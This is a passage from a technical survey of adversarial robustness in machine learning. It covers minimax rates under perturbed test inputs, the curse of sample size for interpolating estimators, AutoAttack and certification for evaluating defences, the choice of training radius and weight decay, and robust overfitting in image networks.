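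They also proved a version for zero–one loss. In this setting, each of N columns has a positive point at height μ and a negative point at height −μ. The classifier sets a threshold height in each column, using zero where it has no data. If ε is greater than 2μ, protecting a positive training point requires a threshold so low that the classifier misclassifies the negative point in that column. Each newly observed column therefore raises the standard error. With ten columns, the expected standard error rises from 5% after one example to 44% after 20, while the expected robust error falls from 95% to 56%.

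For regression, Peng and Yang proved that more data can raise the robust error itself, an effect they call the curse of sample size. Their result covers every estimator that fits all the noisy training labels exactly or almost exactly. An adversary can move a new input to a nearby training input, where the estimator's prediction reproduces the noise in that example's label. A larger sample puts more training inputs within the adversary's range, and the adversary can choose the one with the largest noise.

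Suppose that inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, the test radius is 0.01 and the noise is normal with variance σ². With 100 training examples, about two training inputs are within the test radius of a typical test input, and noise alone adds about 1.5σ² to the expected robust error of an interpolating estimator. With 10,000 examples, about 200 are within the radius, and noise adds about 9σ². In d dimensions, with n examples and test radius r, the estimator's robust error eventually grows in proportion to log(nr^d) as n increases, so it ends up worse than an estimator that always predicts zero.

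This cannot be detected from the standard error. In a simulation with 80 examples, Peng and Yang compared an ordinary local polynomial fit with a similar estimator that interpolates. Without an adversary, the median error was 0.072 for the ordinary fit and 0.093 for the interpolating one. At a test radius of 0.05, on inputs between −2 and 2, the errors were 0.158 and 0.827.

An estimator can avoid the extra error by leaving residuals of at least a constant times √(log n). Peng and Yang conclude that no neural network of any architecture can be optimally robust if it nearly interpolates noisy data. However, their formal result covers only networks whose squared training residuals sum to less than a fixed multiple of σ², which is a stricter condition than bounding the average.

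The curse applies to estimators that fit the labels at clean inputs, as standard training encourages them to do. Adversarial training at the same radius cannot fit every noisy label once the balls around the training inputs overlap, because one prediction in the overlap would have to match two different labels. In the setting where Peng and Yang's result is most damaging, minimising the worst-case loss therefore discourages the exact fit that causes the problem.

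## How well any procedure can do against perturbed test inputs

A high robust error after adversarial training may be the fault of the method, or the task may be too hard for any method with the data available. Statisticians tell the two apart with the minimax risk, the best worst-case performance that any procedure can guarantee. A procedure here is any rule that turns a clean training sample into a predictor, whatever it costs to run. Each procedure has a data distribution, within some class, on which its expected robust error is highest. The minimax risk is the lowest that any procedure can make this highest error:

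V_n = min over procedures f̂ of max over distributions in the class of E[ R_rob(f̂) ].

The class has to be restricted, because if the true regression function f* could be any function, a finite sample would give no information about its values between the training inputs. Schmidt and colleagues restricted the class to pairs of Gaussian distributions for their lower bound on sample size. Peng and Yang assumed only that f* is smooth, a setting called nonparametric regression.

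### The rate for smooth regression functions

A Hölder class is a set of functions defined by a smoothness β and a constant C. For β up to 1, it contains the bounded functions with |f(x) − f(z)| ≤ C‖x − z‖^β. At β = 1 these are Lipschitz functions, whose slope never exceeds C. The square root function on the interval from 0 to 1 has infinite slope at zero, so it is rougher, with β = 1/2. For β above 1, the function must have bounded derivatives up to the largest whole order below β, and the derivatives of that order must satisfy the same inequality with exponent β minus that order.

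Peng and Yang also assume that the inputs cover the unit cube in d dimensions with a density bounded above and away from zero, and that the noise has light tails. They measure squared error against f*(x). With ε for the test radius, their theorem is

V_n ≍ ε^(2 min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β + d)),

where ≍ means that the ratio of the two sides stays between positive constants that do not depend on n or ε. The second term is the classical rate for unperturbed inputs, and the first is the price of the attack. The shape of the perturbation set hardly matters. An adversary who can move inputs only along one fixed direction does as much damage, up to a constant, as one who can use the whole ball.

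For a Lipschitz function of one input and 1,000 observations, the classical term is 1,000^(−2/3) = 0.01 and the attack term is ε². Ignoring constants, their sum is 0.01 + ε².

| Test radius ε | Attack term | Rate with 1,000 observations | Rate with 1,000,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0101 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.0901 |

With 1,000 observations, the two terms are equal at ε = 0.1, the critical perturbation size. Smaller perturbations change the minimax risk by at most a constant factor, while for larger ones the attack term dominates and more data barely help. The critical size shrinks as the sample grows, to 0.01 with a million observations.

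In general, the critical size is n^(−1/(2β + d)) for β up to 1 and n^(−β/(2β + d)) for larger β. With 1,000 observations and one input variable (d = 1), it is about 0.03 at β = 1/2, 0.1 at β = 1 and 0.06 at β = 2. It falls beyond β = 1 because very smooth functions can still have steep slopes, so the attack term stays at ε² while the classical term keeps shrinking as β increases.

The constants can change these figures considerably. Suppose the slope is at most L, the noise has standard deviation σ, and the learner averages the labels within a distance h of each point. The squared bias is up to L²h² and the variance is roughly σ²/(nh). These balance at h = (σ²/(L²n))^(1/3), and the attack's contribution, L²ε², exceeds them once ε is larger than about this h. This threshold is 0.1 for L = σ = 1, but only 0.04 for L = 2 and σ = 0.5.

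### Why neither term is avoidable

The classical term is a lower bound because the adversary may leave every input unchanged. The attack term remains even when the learner knows f* exactly, because the x′ that the predictor receives could have come from different nearby inputs x. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks*, worked this out for the error at the worst input instead of the error averaged over inputs. The best prediction at x′ is halfway between the largest and smallest values of f* at those nearby inputs, and its error is half that range. For f*(x) = |x|, the best prediction at zero is ε/2. If f* jumps from 0 to 1, the best prediction near the jump is 1/2, and the error stays at 1/2 however small ε is.

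The same formula gives a procedure that fits f̃ to the clean data by any standard method, then predicts the midpoint between the largest and smallest values of f̃ within reach of x′. If f̃ is within s of f* everywhere, its largest and smallest values are within s of the true ones, and so is their midpoint. The adversarial error is then at most s plus the error of the ideal predictor. No procedure can guarantee an error below the larger of the standard minimax risk and the ideal predictor's largest error, so if f̃ is minimax without an adversary, this procedure is within a factor of two of the best possible.

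The lower bound for average error is harder to prove because the usual hard cases in nonparametric statistics, small bumps added to the zero function, are too flat for an adversary to exploit. For β up to 1, Peng and Yang instead start from a function that rises and falls by an amount of order ε^β in every stretch of length 8ε. A predictor close to this function varies just as much, which the adversary can exploit, while a predictor far from it has high error even on unperturbed inputs.

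### A local polynomial fit to clean data

Peng and Yang's estimator for average error attains the rate, and it never searches for a perturbation.

1. Divide the unit cube into equal cells with sides of about h, the bandwidth.
2. For each cell, take the training examples within h of its centre and fit a polynomial to their labels by weighted least squares. For a Lipschitz function, a constant is enough.
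3. Where the examples barely determine the polynomial, add a small ridge penalty. Where there are no examples, predict zero.
4. Predict at any input, altered or not, with the polynomial of the cell it falls in.

The bandwidth h is of the order of the larger of ε and n^(−1/(2β + d)). For β up to 1, h is the usual bandwidth when ε is below the critical perturbation size, and is proportional to ε above it. In the Lipschitz example with 1,000 observations, h would be about 0.1 for any radius up to 0.1, and about 0.3 at radius 0.3.

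The proof rests on the inequality

R_rob ≤ 2 E[ max over x′ in A(x) of (f̂(x′) − f*(x′))² ] + 2 E[ max over x′ in A(x) of (f*(x′) − f*(x))² ].

The last term depends only on f* and is of the order of the attack term. The other term is the estimation error at the worst point the adversary can reach, which can be large even when the average error is low. A predictor could be badly wrong at e^n evenly spaced points and still have zero average error, but an adversary with a radius of e^(−n) could always reach one of those points. Fitting one polynomial per cell rules out such isolated spikes.

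If the cells are much smaller than ε, the adversary can pick the one with the largest estimation error from many cells within reach. Widening the cells to about ε leaves only a few within reach. This adds bias, but of no larger order than the attack term, which the learner cannot avoid anyway.

In simulations in the 2026 paper by Peng and Yang, with f*(x) = x + cos(3x) and radius 0.1, an ordinary local polynomial fit had a median robust error of 0.191 with 80 training examples and 0.121 with 300. Predicting with f* itself would still give an error of roughly 0.07 because the test inputs are perturbed, which is more than half of the error with 300 examples.

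### Unknown smoothness and unknown radius

The bandwidth above depends on β and ε, which a learner rarely knows. Lepski's method, from the early 1990s, chooses the bandwidth from the data, separately in each part of the input space. A small bandwidth gives a noisy fit with little bias, while a large one reduces the noise but adds bias. The method takes the largest bandwidth h whose fit differs from the fit at every smaller bandwidth h′ by at most a constant times √(log n/(nh′^d)), which is about as much as noise alone would cause. A larger difference suggests that the fit at h has smoothed away real structure.

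Peng and Yang proved that the resulting estimator has a robust error of order

ε^(2 min(1, β)) + (n/log n)^(−2β/(2β + d)).

The logarithm affects only the classical term. In the Lipschitz example, it reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 to about 145, which raises that term from 0.01 to 0.036. It is an open question whether any adaptive method could avoid this increase.

This estimator does not use ε, so a single fit is nearly optimal at every test radius. The wider bandwidth in the previous subsection is therefore sufficient but not necessary for the rate. Once the attack term dominates, an estimator fitted without accounting for the adversary attains the same order, though widening the bandwidth can still improve the constant.

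### Linear regression

When f* is linear, the number of coefficients p replaces smoothness as the measure of difficulty. Xing and colleagues turn their ridge formula for the best coefficients under ℓ2 attack into a two-stage estimator. The learner first estimates the true coefficients β0 and the input covariance Σ by standard methods, then substitutes both into the formula for the robust error and minimises it. With least squares and the sample covariance in the first stage, the result is exactly

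β̂ = (XᵀX/n + λ̂I)⁻¹ Xᵀy/n,

a ridge estimator whose penalty λ̂ comes from the attack size and the estimates.

For independent standard normal inputs and a radius between the two thresholds given earlier, 0.80 and 1.25, the ideal penalty is

λ = (ε² − 0.80ε)/(1 − 0.80ε).

At ε = 1 the formula gives λ = 1, which halves every coefficient. With ‖β0‖2 = 1, the robust error is then 0.90, compared with 1 for both the true coefficients and coefficients of zero.

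Xing and colleagues proved that the expected squared distance between β̂ and the robust target is of order p/n, and that no estimator can improve on this order when p is small relative to n. They proved optimality only for the coefficients. For the robust error, they proved convergence, with a bound they describe as not tight.

Estimating the robust target is harder than estimating β0. Without label noise, least squares recovers β0 exactly once there are enough examples, but the target also depends on Σ, which the learner still has to estimate. Unlabelled inputs help to estimate Σ. If only a few coefficients are nonzero, a better first-stage estimate of β0 helps too. In a simulation with 200 examples and 300 coefficients, ten of them nonzero, the two-stage estimator at radius 1 had a robust error of 1.58 starting from least squares and 1.14 starting from the lasso. The lowest attainable robust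 error was 0.78.

### Classifiers need more smoothing

Small input perturbations do less harm in regression because they change a smooth prediction only slightly, whereas they can flip a classifier's output near the decision boundary. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, found the minimax rate for classification, measuring how far the robust error exceeds the lowest possible standard error.

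Let η(x) be the probability of the positive class at x, and suppose that η exceeds 1/2 only on a short interval of width w, by an amount of order w^β. Predicting the negative class everywhere adds about w^(β+1) to the standard error. If a classifier instead predicts the positive class on the interval, it has a boundary at each end, and an adversary can change its prediction at any input within ε of a boundary, which adds about ε to the robust error. Predicting the negative class everywhere is therefore better when w is below ε^(1/(β+1)). For a Lipschitz η (β = 1) and ε = 0.01, this applies to intervals narrower than about 0.1. The bandwidth therefore has to be at least of order ε^(1/(β+1)), much wider than the ε used in regression.

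The rate also depends on how often η is close to 1/2. If η is Lipschitz, the input is one-dimensional, and the share of inputs with η within t of 1/2 is at most of order √t, the rate is n^(−1/2) + ε^(3/4). With 1,000 examples, the critical perturbation size is then 0.01, a tenth of its value in the regression example.

Here robustness and standard accuracy do conflict, because a classifier with the optimal standard rate has to keep some intervals that a robust one should erase. At ε = n^(−1/2), requiring the optimal standard rate raises the robust rate from n^(−3/8) to n^(−1/3). This is an increase by a factor of n^(1/24), which is only 1.3 for 1,000 examples and 1.8 for a million.

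The researchers compared their local polynomial classifier with adversarially trained networks on 569 breast cancer cases with three features each. Averaged over test radii from 0 to 0.08, the error was 6.4% for the polynomial classifier, 6.8% for PGD training and 7.0% for TRADES, with standard errors of about 0.2 percentage points. The polynomial classifier used worst-case perturbations to choose its bandwidth but not to fit the polynomials.

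### Neural networks and images

Some neural networks can also attain the regression rate without adversarial training. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, studied extremely wide networks, whose weights move so little during training that the network behaves like a linear model on fixed features. They assume that f* lies in a Sobolev class, which limits the average size of its derivatives up to order s. Gradient descent on clean data attains the minimax rate if it stops at a time that depends on n, d and s but not on ε. If it continues until the network fits the noisy labels, it suffers from the curse of sample size.

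Peng and Yang found a similar pattern when they trained an ordinary network to predict the fuel consumption of cars from weight and horsepower. Between the 30th and the 1,000th pass through the data, the standard error rose by 14%, while the robust error at radius 0.1 rose from 1.31 to 3.04. The robust error was lowest after about 20 passes.

Peng and Yang say it is still an open question whether adversarial training itself attains the minimax rate. In *Sup-Norm Convergence of Deep Neural Network Estimator for Nonparametric Regression*, Imaizumi (2023) proved that ordinary adversarial training makes network estimators inconsistent, meaning they do not converge to f* as data accumulate. He also proved that a corrected version converges at the optimal rate for the error at the worst input. The inconsistency result does not settle the question for robust error, because at a fixed test radius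 the best predictor under attack can differ from f*.

For images, these rates are as uninformative as Kim and Kwon's bound. On CIFAR-10, the classical term for a Lipschitz function is 0.993. Hou and colleagues' theorem avoids such slow rates only by requiring s to exceed d/2, which for CIFAR-10 means more than 1,536 derivatives. Real images also violate the assumption about the density, because they occupy a tiny part of the unit cube. So we cannot tell from the theory whether another procedure, given the same 50,000 images, could do much better than the 54% robust error that Mądry and colleagues measured for adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

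## Choosing the training radius and other settings from clean held-out data

The theory gives the order of a good bandwidth or penalty but rarely its value, and it gives almost no guidance for images. In practice, learners fit several models with different settings and compare their robust errors on held-out clean examples. Each fitted model is independent of these examples, so the estimate of its robust error is unbiased.

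To estimate the robust error, the learner attacks each held-out example at the test radius and counts how many the model gets wrong, before or after the perturbation. With 10,000 examples and a robust error near 50%, chance moves the estimate by about half a percentage point. Comparing many models costs little extra precision. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimates for K models on m examples all lie within

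√( log(2K/δ) / (2m) )

of their expected values. For m = 12,000 and δ = 0.05, that is 1.2 points for one model and 1.8 points for 50. The lowest of many estimates is usually a little too low, so the final score of the chosen model should come from a separate test set.

### Bounds from attacks and from certification

The inner maximisation is the harder problem, because an attack can miss a harmful perturbation that exists elsewhere in the set. Any mistake the attack does find is a real failure, which anyone can confirm by running the model on the perturbed input. The error under attack is therefore a lower bound on the robust error on the held-out examples.

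Let a_k be the error that the attack finds on model k, and u_k the share of examples on which the model can be made to fail but the attack misses the failure, so that the robust error is a_k + u_k. If the learner picks the model k with the lowest a_k, its robust error exceeds that of the best model b by at most u_k − u_b. The learner therefore still picks the best model if the attack misses the same share on every model. If the shares differ, choosing the lowest a_k favours models on which the attack works badly.

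Certification gives an upper bound on robust error. It tries to prove, for each example, that no perturbation in the set makes the model wrong, and it counts every example without a proof as an error. For a linear classifier, the proof is a check that the margin exceeds ε times the dual norm of the weights, and the upper and lower bounds are equal. For a network, a simple method starts from the range of each input coordinate and computes, layer by layer, an interval containing every value each unit could take. If the interval for the correct class's score lies entirely above the intervals for all other classes, the example is certified.

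These intervals can be much too wide. Suppose two hidden units both compute max(0, x), and the output is 0.1 plus the first unit minus the second. The output is always 0.1. But if x can lie between 0 and 0.5, the method gives each unit the interval from 0 to 0.5 and the output the interval from −0.4 to 0.6, so it cannot certify the output's sign. Tighter methods keep track of how the units depend on each other, but they take longer.

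Randomised smoothing certifies a different classifier, which takes a majority vote of the network's answers on many noisy copies of the input. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and the network labels a share p > 1/2 of the noisy copies correctly, no ℓ2 perturbation shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p) can change the vote. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the guaranteed radius is 1.16. The learner has to estimate p by sampling, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

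When the bounds from attacks and certification are both tight, they nearly determine the robust error. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, report an MNIST network with 93.96% accuracy under attack at radius 0.3 and a certified accuracy of 93.32%. Its robust error is therefore between 6.0% and 6.7%. However, this network was trained to be certifiable. At that time, certified methods could not match the measured robustness of adversarial training for large perturbations on CIFAR-10, so most comparisons there relied on attacks.

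### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed a standard set of attacks, called AutoAttack, because many published robust accuracies came from poorly adjusted PGD attacks. One cause of trouble is the cross-entropy loss. If z_i is the score of class i, p_i its probability and y the right class, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is

(p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ_(i≠y) p_i∇z_i.

Suppose the correct class's score is 200 above the next highest. The other classes' probabilities are then at most e⁻²⁰⁰, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient is therefore zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. Dividing every score by 100 makes the gradient usable again without changing any predictions. This is gradient masking, in which harmful perturbations exist but the gradients do not lead to them.

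Croce and Hein therefore added a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. It is the highest wrong-class score minus the right-class score, all divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Scores of 300, 100 and 50, with the right class first, give (100 − 300)/(300 − 50) = −0.8, and so do scores of 3, 1 and 0.5.

AutoAttack combines four searches:

- PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, halves them when progress stalls, and then resumes from the best point so far.
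- The same procedure on a version of the scale-free loss, run towards each of nine wrong classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches a wrong class, again for nine classes.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses only the model's scores, so masked gradients do not affect it.

An example counts as a failure if any of the four attacks succeeds on it. The attack settings are the same for every model, so the result does not depend on how well someone tuned them.

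Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported for all but one model, and more than 10 points lower for 13 of them. Some rankings reversed. One CIFAR-10 model had a reported robust accuracy of 68.7%, compared with 62.5% for the self-training model of Carmon and colleagues, but under AutoAttack its accuracy was 36.5% and the self-training model's was 59.5%.

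The four searches also failed on different models. On one network, the cross-entropy search left accuracy at 89.5%, while the scale-free search reduced it to zero. On another, FAB found no failures, but Square Attack cut accuracy from 79.3% to 20.4%. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and do not present it as the strongest possible attack.

### How a weak attack picks the wrong model

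*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) compared training methods under two attacks. The weaker was 40-step PGD on the margin loss, which is the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score. The stronger combined AutoAttack's two gradient searches with a third attack aimed at each wrong class. The robust accuracies below are for CIFAR-10 at a test radius of 8/255. The second column gives the loss used for the inner maximisation during training.

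| Training method | Inner loss | Weaker attack | Stronger attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | cross-entropy | 53.87% | 50.80% |
| Adversarial training | margin | 54.72% | 48.79% |
| TRADES | cross-entropy | 54.19% | 52.76% |
| TRADES | change in prediction | 53.85% | 51.91% |

A learner who used the weaker attack would choose adversarial training with the margin loss, which is the worst of these four under the stronger attacks, 4 points below the best. The weaker attack maximises the same loss that this method used in training, and Gowal and colleagues attribute the drop to gradient masking. In a more extreme case, the robust accuracy of a large network trained by another method fell from 71.1% under 20-step PGD to 60.6% under the stronger attacks.

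The number of held-out examples also matters. Gowal and colleagues used 1,024 to decide which version of each network to keep. At that size, chance alone moves an estimate by about 1.6 points, more than the whole range of the weaker attack's results in the table.

Standard accuracy is an even worse guide. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) compares four training methods that use a single gradient step for each perturbation. At radius 8/255, plain FGSM training had the highest standard accuracy, 84.9%, but 0.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. The other three methods had standard accuracies between 74.7% and 80.1% and AutoAttack accuracies between 35.8% and 42.4%.

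### Comparing models at several test radii

RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, still uses AutoAttack at one radius for each norm and dataset. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, argue that a single radius gives too little information. They use minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that changes each prediction. If the attack finds a perturbation of size d(x) for each held-out example x, the share of examples with d(x) ≤ ε estimates the robust error at radius ε, so one run covers every radius.

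When Scionis and colleagues varied the test radius, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking. Many of these models had been trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, so the ranking partly reflects how they handle an attack they were not meant to resist. Some researchers now routinely report results at several radii. For example, *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) gives AutoAttack results at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

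Scionis and colleagues also measured how close AutoAttack comes to the strongest combination of attacks they could assemble. They scored each attack by how much it reduced accuracy across all radii, with 100% for the full combination. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack scored above 98% on all 30 models in the study, but under ℓ2 its score fell as low as 93.7%. Their smaller sets of attacks did at least as well as AutoAttack on 10 of 13 new models under ℓ∞ and on 12 of 13 under ℓ2. AutoAttack is therefore still a good guide for ℓ∞ comparisons, although this kind of score cannot account for failures that every known attack misses.

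Scionis and colleagues propose ranking models by their average robustness over the whole range of radii, which avoids having to choose one. This is reasonable when the adversary's strength is unknown. A learner who knows the test radius should still compare models at that radius, because a model with good average robustness can perform poorly there.

### Should the training radius equal the test radius?

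Training at the test radius minimises the right criterion when data are unlimited. With a limited sample, the training radius also determines how strongly training shrinks the weights, and the radius that gives the best amount of shrinkage for that sample may differ from the test radius.

The 101-coordinate example shows the difference. The test radius there is 0.15, and no classifier has a robust error below about 20%. Suppose that the learner maximises the average worst-case margin over weight vectors of length at most 1. If u is the average of y_i x_i over the training set, this means maximising

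w·u − ε_train‖w‖1.

The solution moves every coordinate of u towards zero by ε_train, stops at zero, and rescales the result. Typical robust errors are as follows.

| Training radius | 50 examples | 500 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 33% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 22% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 20% |

The weak coordinates have a true mean of 0.1, but with 50 examples their averages vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.14. About 40 of the 100 averages therefore exceed 0.15 in absolute value, and those coordinates keep some weight, which the adversary can exploit. A larger training radius removes these coordinates. With 500 examples, training at the test radius works nearly as well because the averages are more accurate. A radius above 1 would usually remove the strong coordinate too, leaving no classifier.

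The best training radius can also be smaller than the test radius. In the linear model of Clarysse and colleagues, where perturbations target the signal, the best radius is zero when training examples are scarce.

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi calculated the best training radius for two Gaussian classes by fixing the test radius in their exact formulas and varying the training radius. The best training radius generally differed from the test radius and depended on the norm and the number of examples per coordinate.

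The best ℓ∞ training radius was above zero even for unaltered test inputs, and it fell as the number of examples per coordinate grew. The best radius also fell with more data in an example with a test radius of 0.3 on the normalised scale. (The text calls these perturbations ℓ∞, but the figure caption has ℓ1.) Ribeiro and colleagues likewise found in regression experiments that the best training radius did not always equal the test radius.

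Gowal and colleagues tried training neural networks with radii 1.1 and 1.2 times the test radius of 8/255. They used CIFAR-10, either alone or with 500,000 extra images that a classifier had labelled.

| Training radius | Standard accuracy, CIFAR-10 alone | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 alone | Robust accuracy, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 84.85% | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| 8.8/255 | 82.13% | 51.65% | 58.72% |
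| 9.6/255 | 83.60% | 51.81% | 58.77% |

The larger radius gained 1.0 point without the extra images and 0.4 points with them. This matches the theoretical pattern that more data favour a smaller radius, but the evidence is weak because repeated runs at 8/255 varied by about 0.25 points, so the 0.4-point gain could easily be chance. TRADES at the original radius reached 51.91% without the extra images, about the same as adversarial training with the larger radius.

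In an earlier study, *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019) found larger departures from the test radius when they tuned the training radius together with the fraction of each batch to perturb. On MNIST, with a test radius of 0.3, the best robust accuracy came from a training radius of 0.49 with 86% of each batch perturbed. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, with a test radius of 0.03, it came from a training radius of 0.049 with 48% perturbed. Robust accuracy collapsed when every example was perturbed at a large radius, which the researchers attribute to networks too small to fit such strong perturbations.

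On SVHN, the most robust setting had 40.0% robust accuracy but only 70.9% standard accuracy, compared with 99.3% after standard training. Duesterwald and colleagues then searched only among settings that lost at most 14 points of standard accuracy. The best of these used a radius of 0.032 and perturbed 22% of each batch. Its robust accuracy was 38.3%, less than 2 points below that of the most robust setting, and its standard accuracy was 85.6%, almost 15 points higher. These robust accuracies come from PGD alone, so a stronger attack might lower them.

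### A radius for sparse regression

In the 101-coordinate example, the training radius has to exceed the chance variation in the weak coordinates. For linear regression with many irrelevant inputs, Ribeiro and colleagues derived a rule based on the same idea. Let the labels be y = Xβ0 + ξ, with n examples and p coefficients. They proved that if

ε_train > 3‖Xᵀξ‖∞ / ‖ξ‖1,

then the coefficients β̂ from ℓ∞ adversarial training satisfy

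(1/n)‖X(β̂ − β0)‖2² ≤ 8ε_train‖β0‖1 · ( ‖ξ‖1/n + 10ε_train‖β0‖1 ).

The left-hand side is the average squared error relative to the true function on the unaltered training inputs. The rule therefore uses the training radius only to control overfitting and does not depend on any test radius.

The noise level cancels in this condition. Suppose the noise is normal with standard deviation σ and no entry of X exceeds M in absolute value. Then ‖Xᵀξ‖∞, the largest of p random sums, is at most about Mσ√(2n log p), and ‖ξ‖1 is about nσ√(2/π), so their ratio is at most about M√(π log p/n). A radius proportional to M√(log p/n) is therefore enough, whereas the corresponding lasso penalty is proportional to Mσ√(log p/n).

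If p does not grow too fast and ‖β0‖1 stays bounded, then for large n this radius is above the threshold at which adversarial training stops fitting the labels exactly. Otherwise the bound would apply to the minimum-norm interpolator, which reproduces all the noise, so the left-hand side would be about σ². This is impossible for large n because the right-hand side shrinks towards zero.

A learner does not know ξ, so Ribeiro and colleagues replaced it with a random normal vector and set the radius in proportion to the resulting ratio. On their wheat data, this rule performed about as well as the lasso with a penalty chosen by five-fold cross-validation. The rule needs only one fit, while cross-validation divides the data into five parts and, for each candidate penalty, fits the model five times, each time testing it on the part left out. But a learner who expects an attack of a particular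 size still needs held-out data to check the robust error.

### Weight decay and other training settings

In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with the three weight decay values most common in earlier papers.

| Weight decay | Standard accuracy | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
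| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |

The choice of weight decay changes robust accuracy by more than 7 points under PGD and almost 6 under AutoAttack, but standard accuracy by less than 0.3. A learner who tuned it on clean held-out images would choose 0.0002 and lose 3.5 points of robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

These differences are as large as many of the improvements reported for new training methods. The original papers on PGD training and TRADES used a weight decay of 0.0002, while several later papers used 0.0005, so comparisons between published results partly reflected the difference in weight decay. When Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES with better settings, it achieved the best AutoAttack results at the time.

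Other settings interact, so changing one at a time can make a good value look bad. Increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 lowered accuracy under PGD from 56.6% to 50.2%, but also raising the learning rate fourfold raised it to 55.5%.

Pang and colleagues also tested a method that weakens the training attack early in training by stopping each search soon after it causes a mistake. On a smaller network, one version raised standard accuracy from 82.5% to 86.6%. It lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points under PGD but by 2.5 points under AutoAttack, so someone who tuned with PGD alone could easily have accepted the change.

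*Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* (2022) offers an explanation for the sensitivity to weight decay by connecting it with robust overfitting. Too small a penalty lets the network overfit, and too large a penalty keeps it from fitting the training data well. The paper proposes adjusting the penalty during training instead of fixing it in advance.

Many learners start with standard training and switch to adversarial training later, and the best settings may differ between the two phases. Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023), in *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, evaluated 19,208 configurations on three datasets in about 50,000 GPU hours. Using separate learning rates, momentum values and batch sizes for the two phases cut the error by up to 80% on clean inputs and up to 43% on perturbed ones.

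Those maxima include cases where the settings for the standard phase were poor. When Mendes and colleagues compared the best separate settings with the best shared settings, the largest reduction was about 30%, and the average reductions were 9% for clean error and 5% for error under attack. These are relative reductions, so a 5% reduction takes a 50% error down by 2.5 percentage points. The reduction cannot be negative, because the separate settings include every shared setting. Some of the average gain may therefore come from choosing the best result among eight times as many configurations. In the cases with the largest gains, the adversarial phase used lower learning rates and smaller batches.

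Mendes and colleagues also found that settings that worked well with FGSM training tended to work well with PGD training, which is slower. A tuning algorithm could therefore try many settings with FGSM and only the promising ones with PGD, which made tuning up to 2.1 times faster. The shortcut is unreliable if FGSM training collapses, as it did in the 2025 comparison, so the final candidates still need to be trained with PGD and tested with a strong attack on held-out data.

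## Robust overfitting in neural networks and what reduces it

The number of passes through the training data also needs tuning, because an adversarially trained network can lose much of its robustness if training goes on too long. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained image networks on PGD perturbations until the training loss levelled off. Past a certain point, the robust training loss kept falling but the robust test error rose, which they called robust overfitting.

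Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a radius of 8/255, a 10-step PGD attack and a WideResNet-28-10, a common image network with 28 layers and ten times the usual width. Training took 200 passes, and the learning rate fell tenfold after pass 100 and again after pass 150. The robust test error reached its lowest value, 43.2%, shortly after the first learning-rate drop and ended at 51.4%. The table shows this experiment and three others with ℓ∞ perturbations. "Best" is the checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) with the lowest robust test error, and "end" is the average over the last five passes.

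| Dataset | Radius | Robust error, best | Robust error, end | Standard error, best | Standard error, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

For ImageNet, Rice and colleagues kept training a published robust model, and its errors varied so much from pass to pass that the size of the increase in robust error is uncertain. On the other three datasets, the standard error fell slightly while the robust error rose. The boundary error on CIFAR-10 therefore increased by almost 9 points, from about 29% to 38%. The researchers plotted the robust training error without giving figures, but at every network width they tried, it was lower at the end of training than at the best checkpoint.

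This result was surprising because ordinary image networks usually keep improving on test images even after they fit every training label, so the standard advice was to train for as long as possible. Larger networks also tend to do better, even when they are already large enough to fit the training set. Under adversarial training, greater width lowered the robust test error but training for too long raised it, although both help a network fit its training data. Doubling the width of the CIFAR-10 network lowered the best robust error from 43.2% to 41.8% and the final one from 51.4% to 48.8%, but the wider network's error still rose 7 points from its best value by the end of training.

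### Early stopping

The simplest remedy is to keep the checkpoint with the lowest robust error on held-out images. Rice and colleagues did this for a PreActResNet-18, using 1,000 held-out CIFAR-10 training images. The checkpoint they chose had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that was best on the test set.

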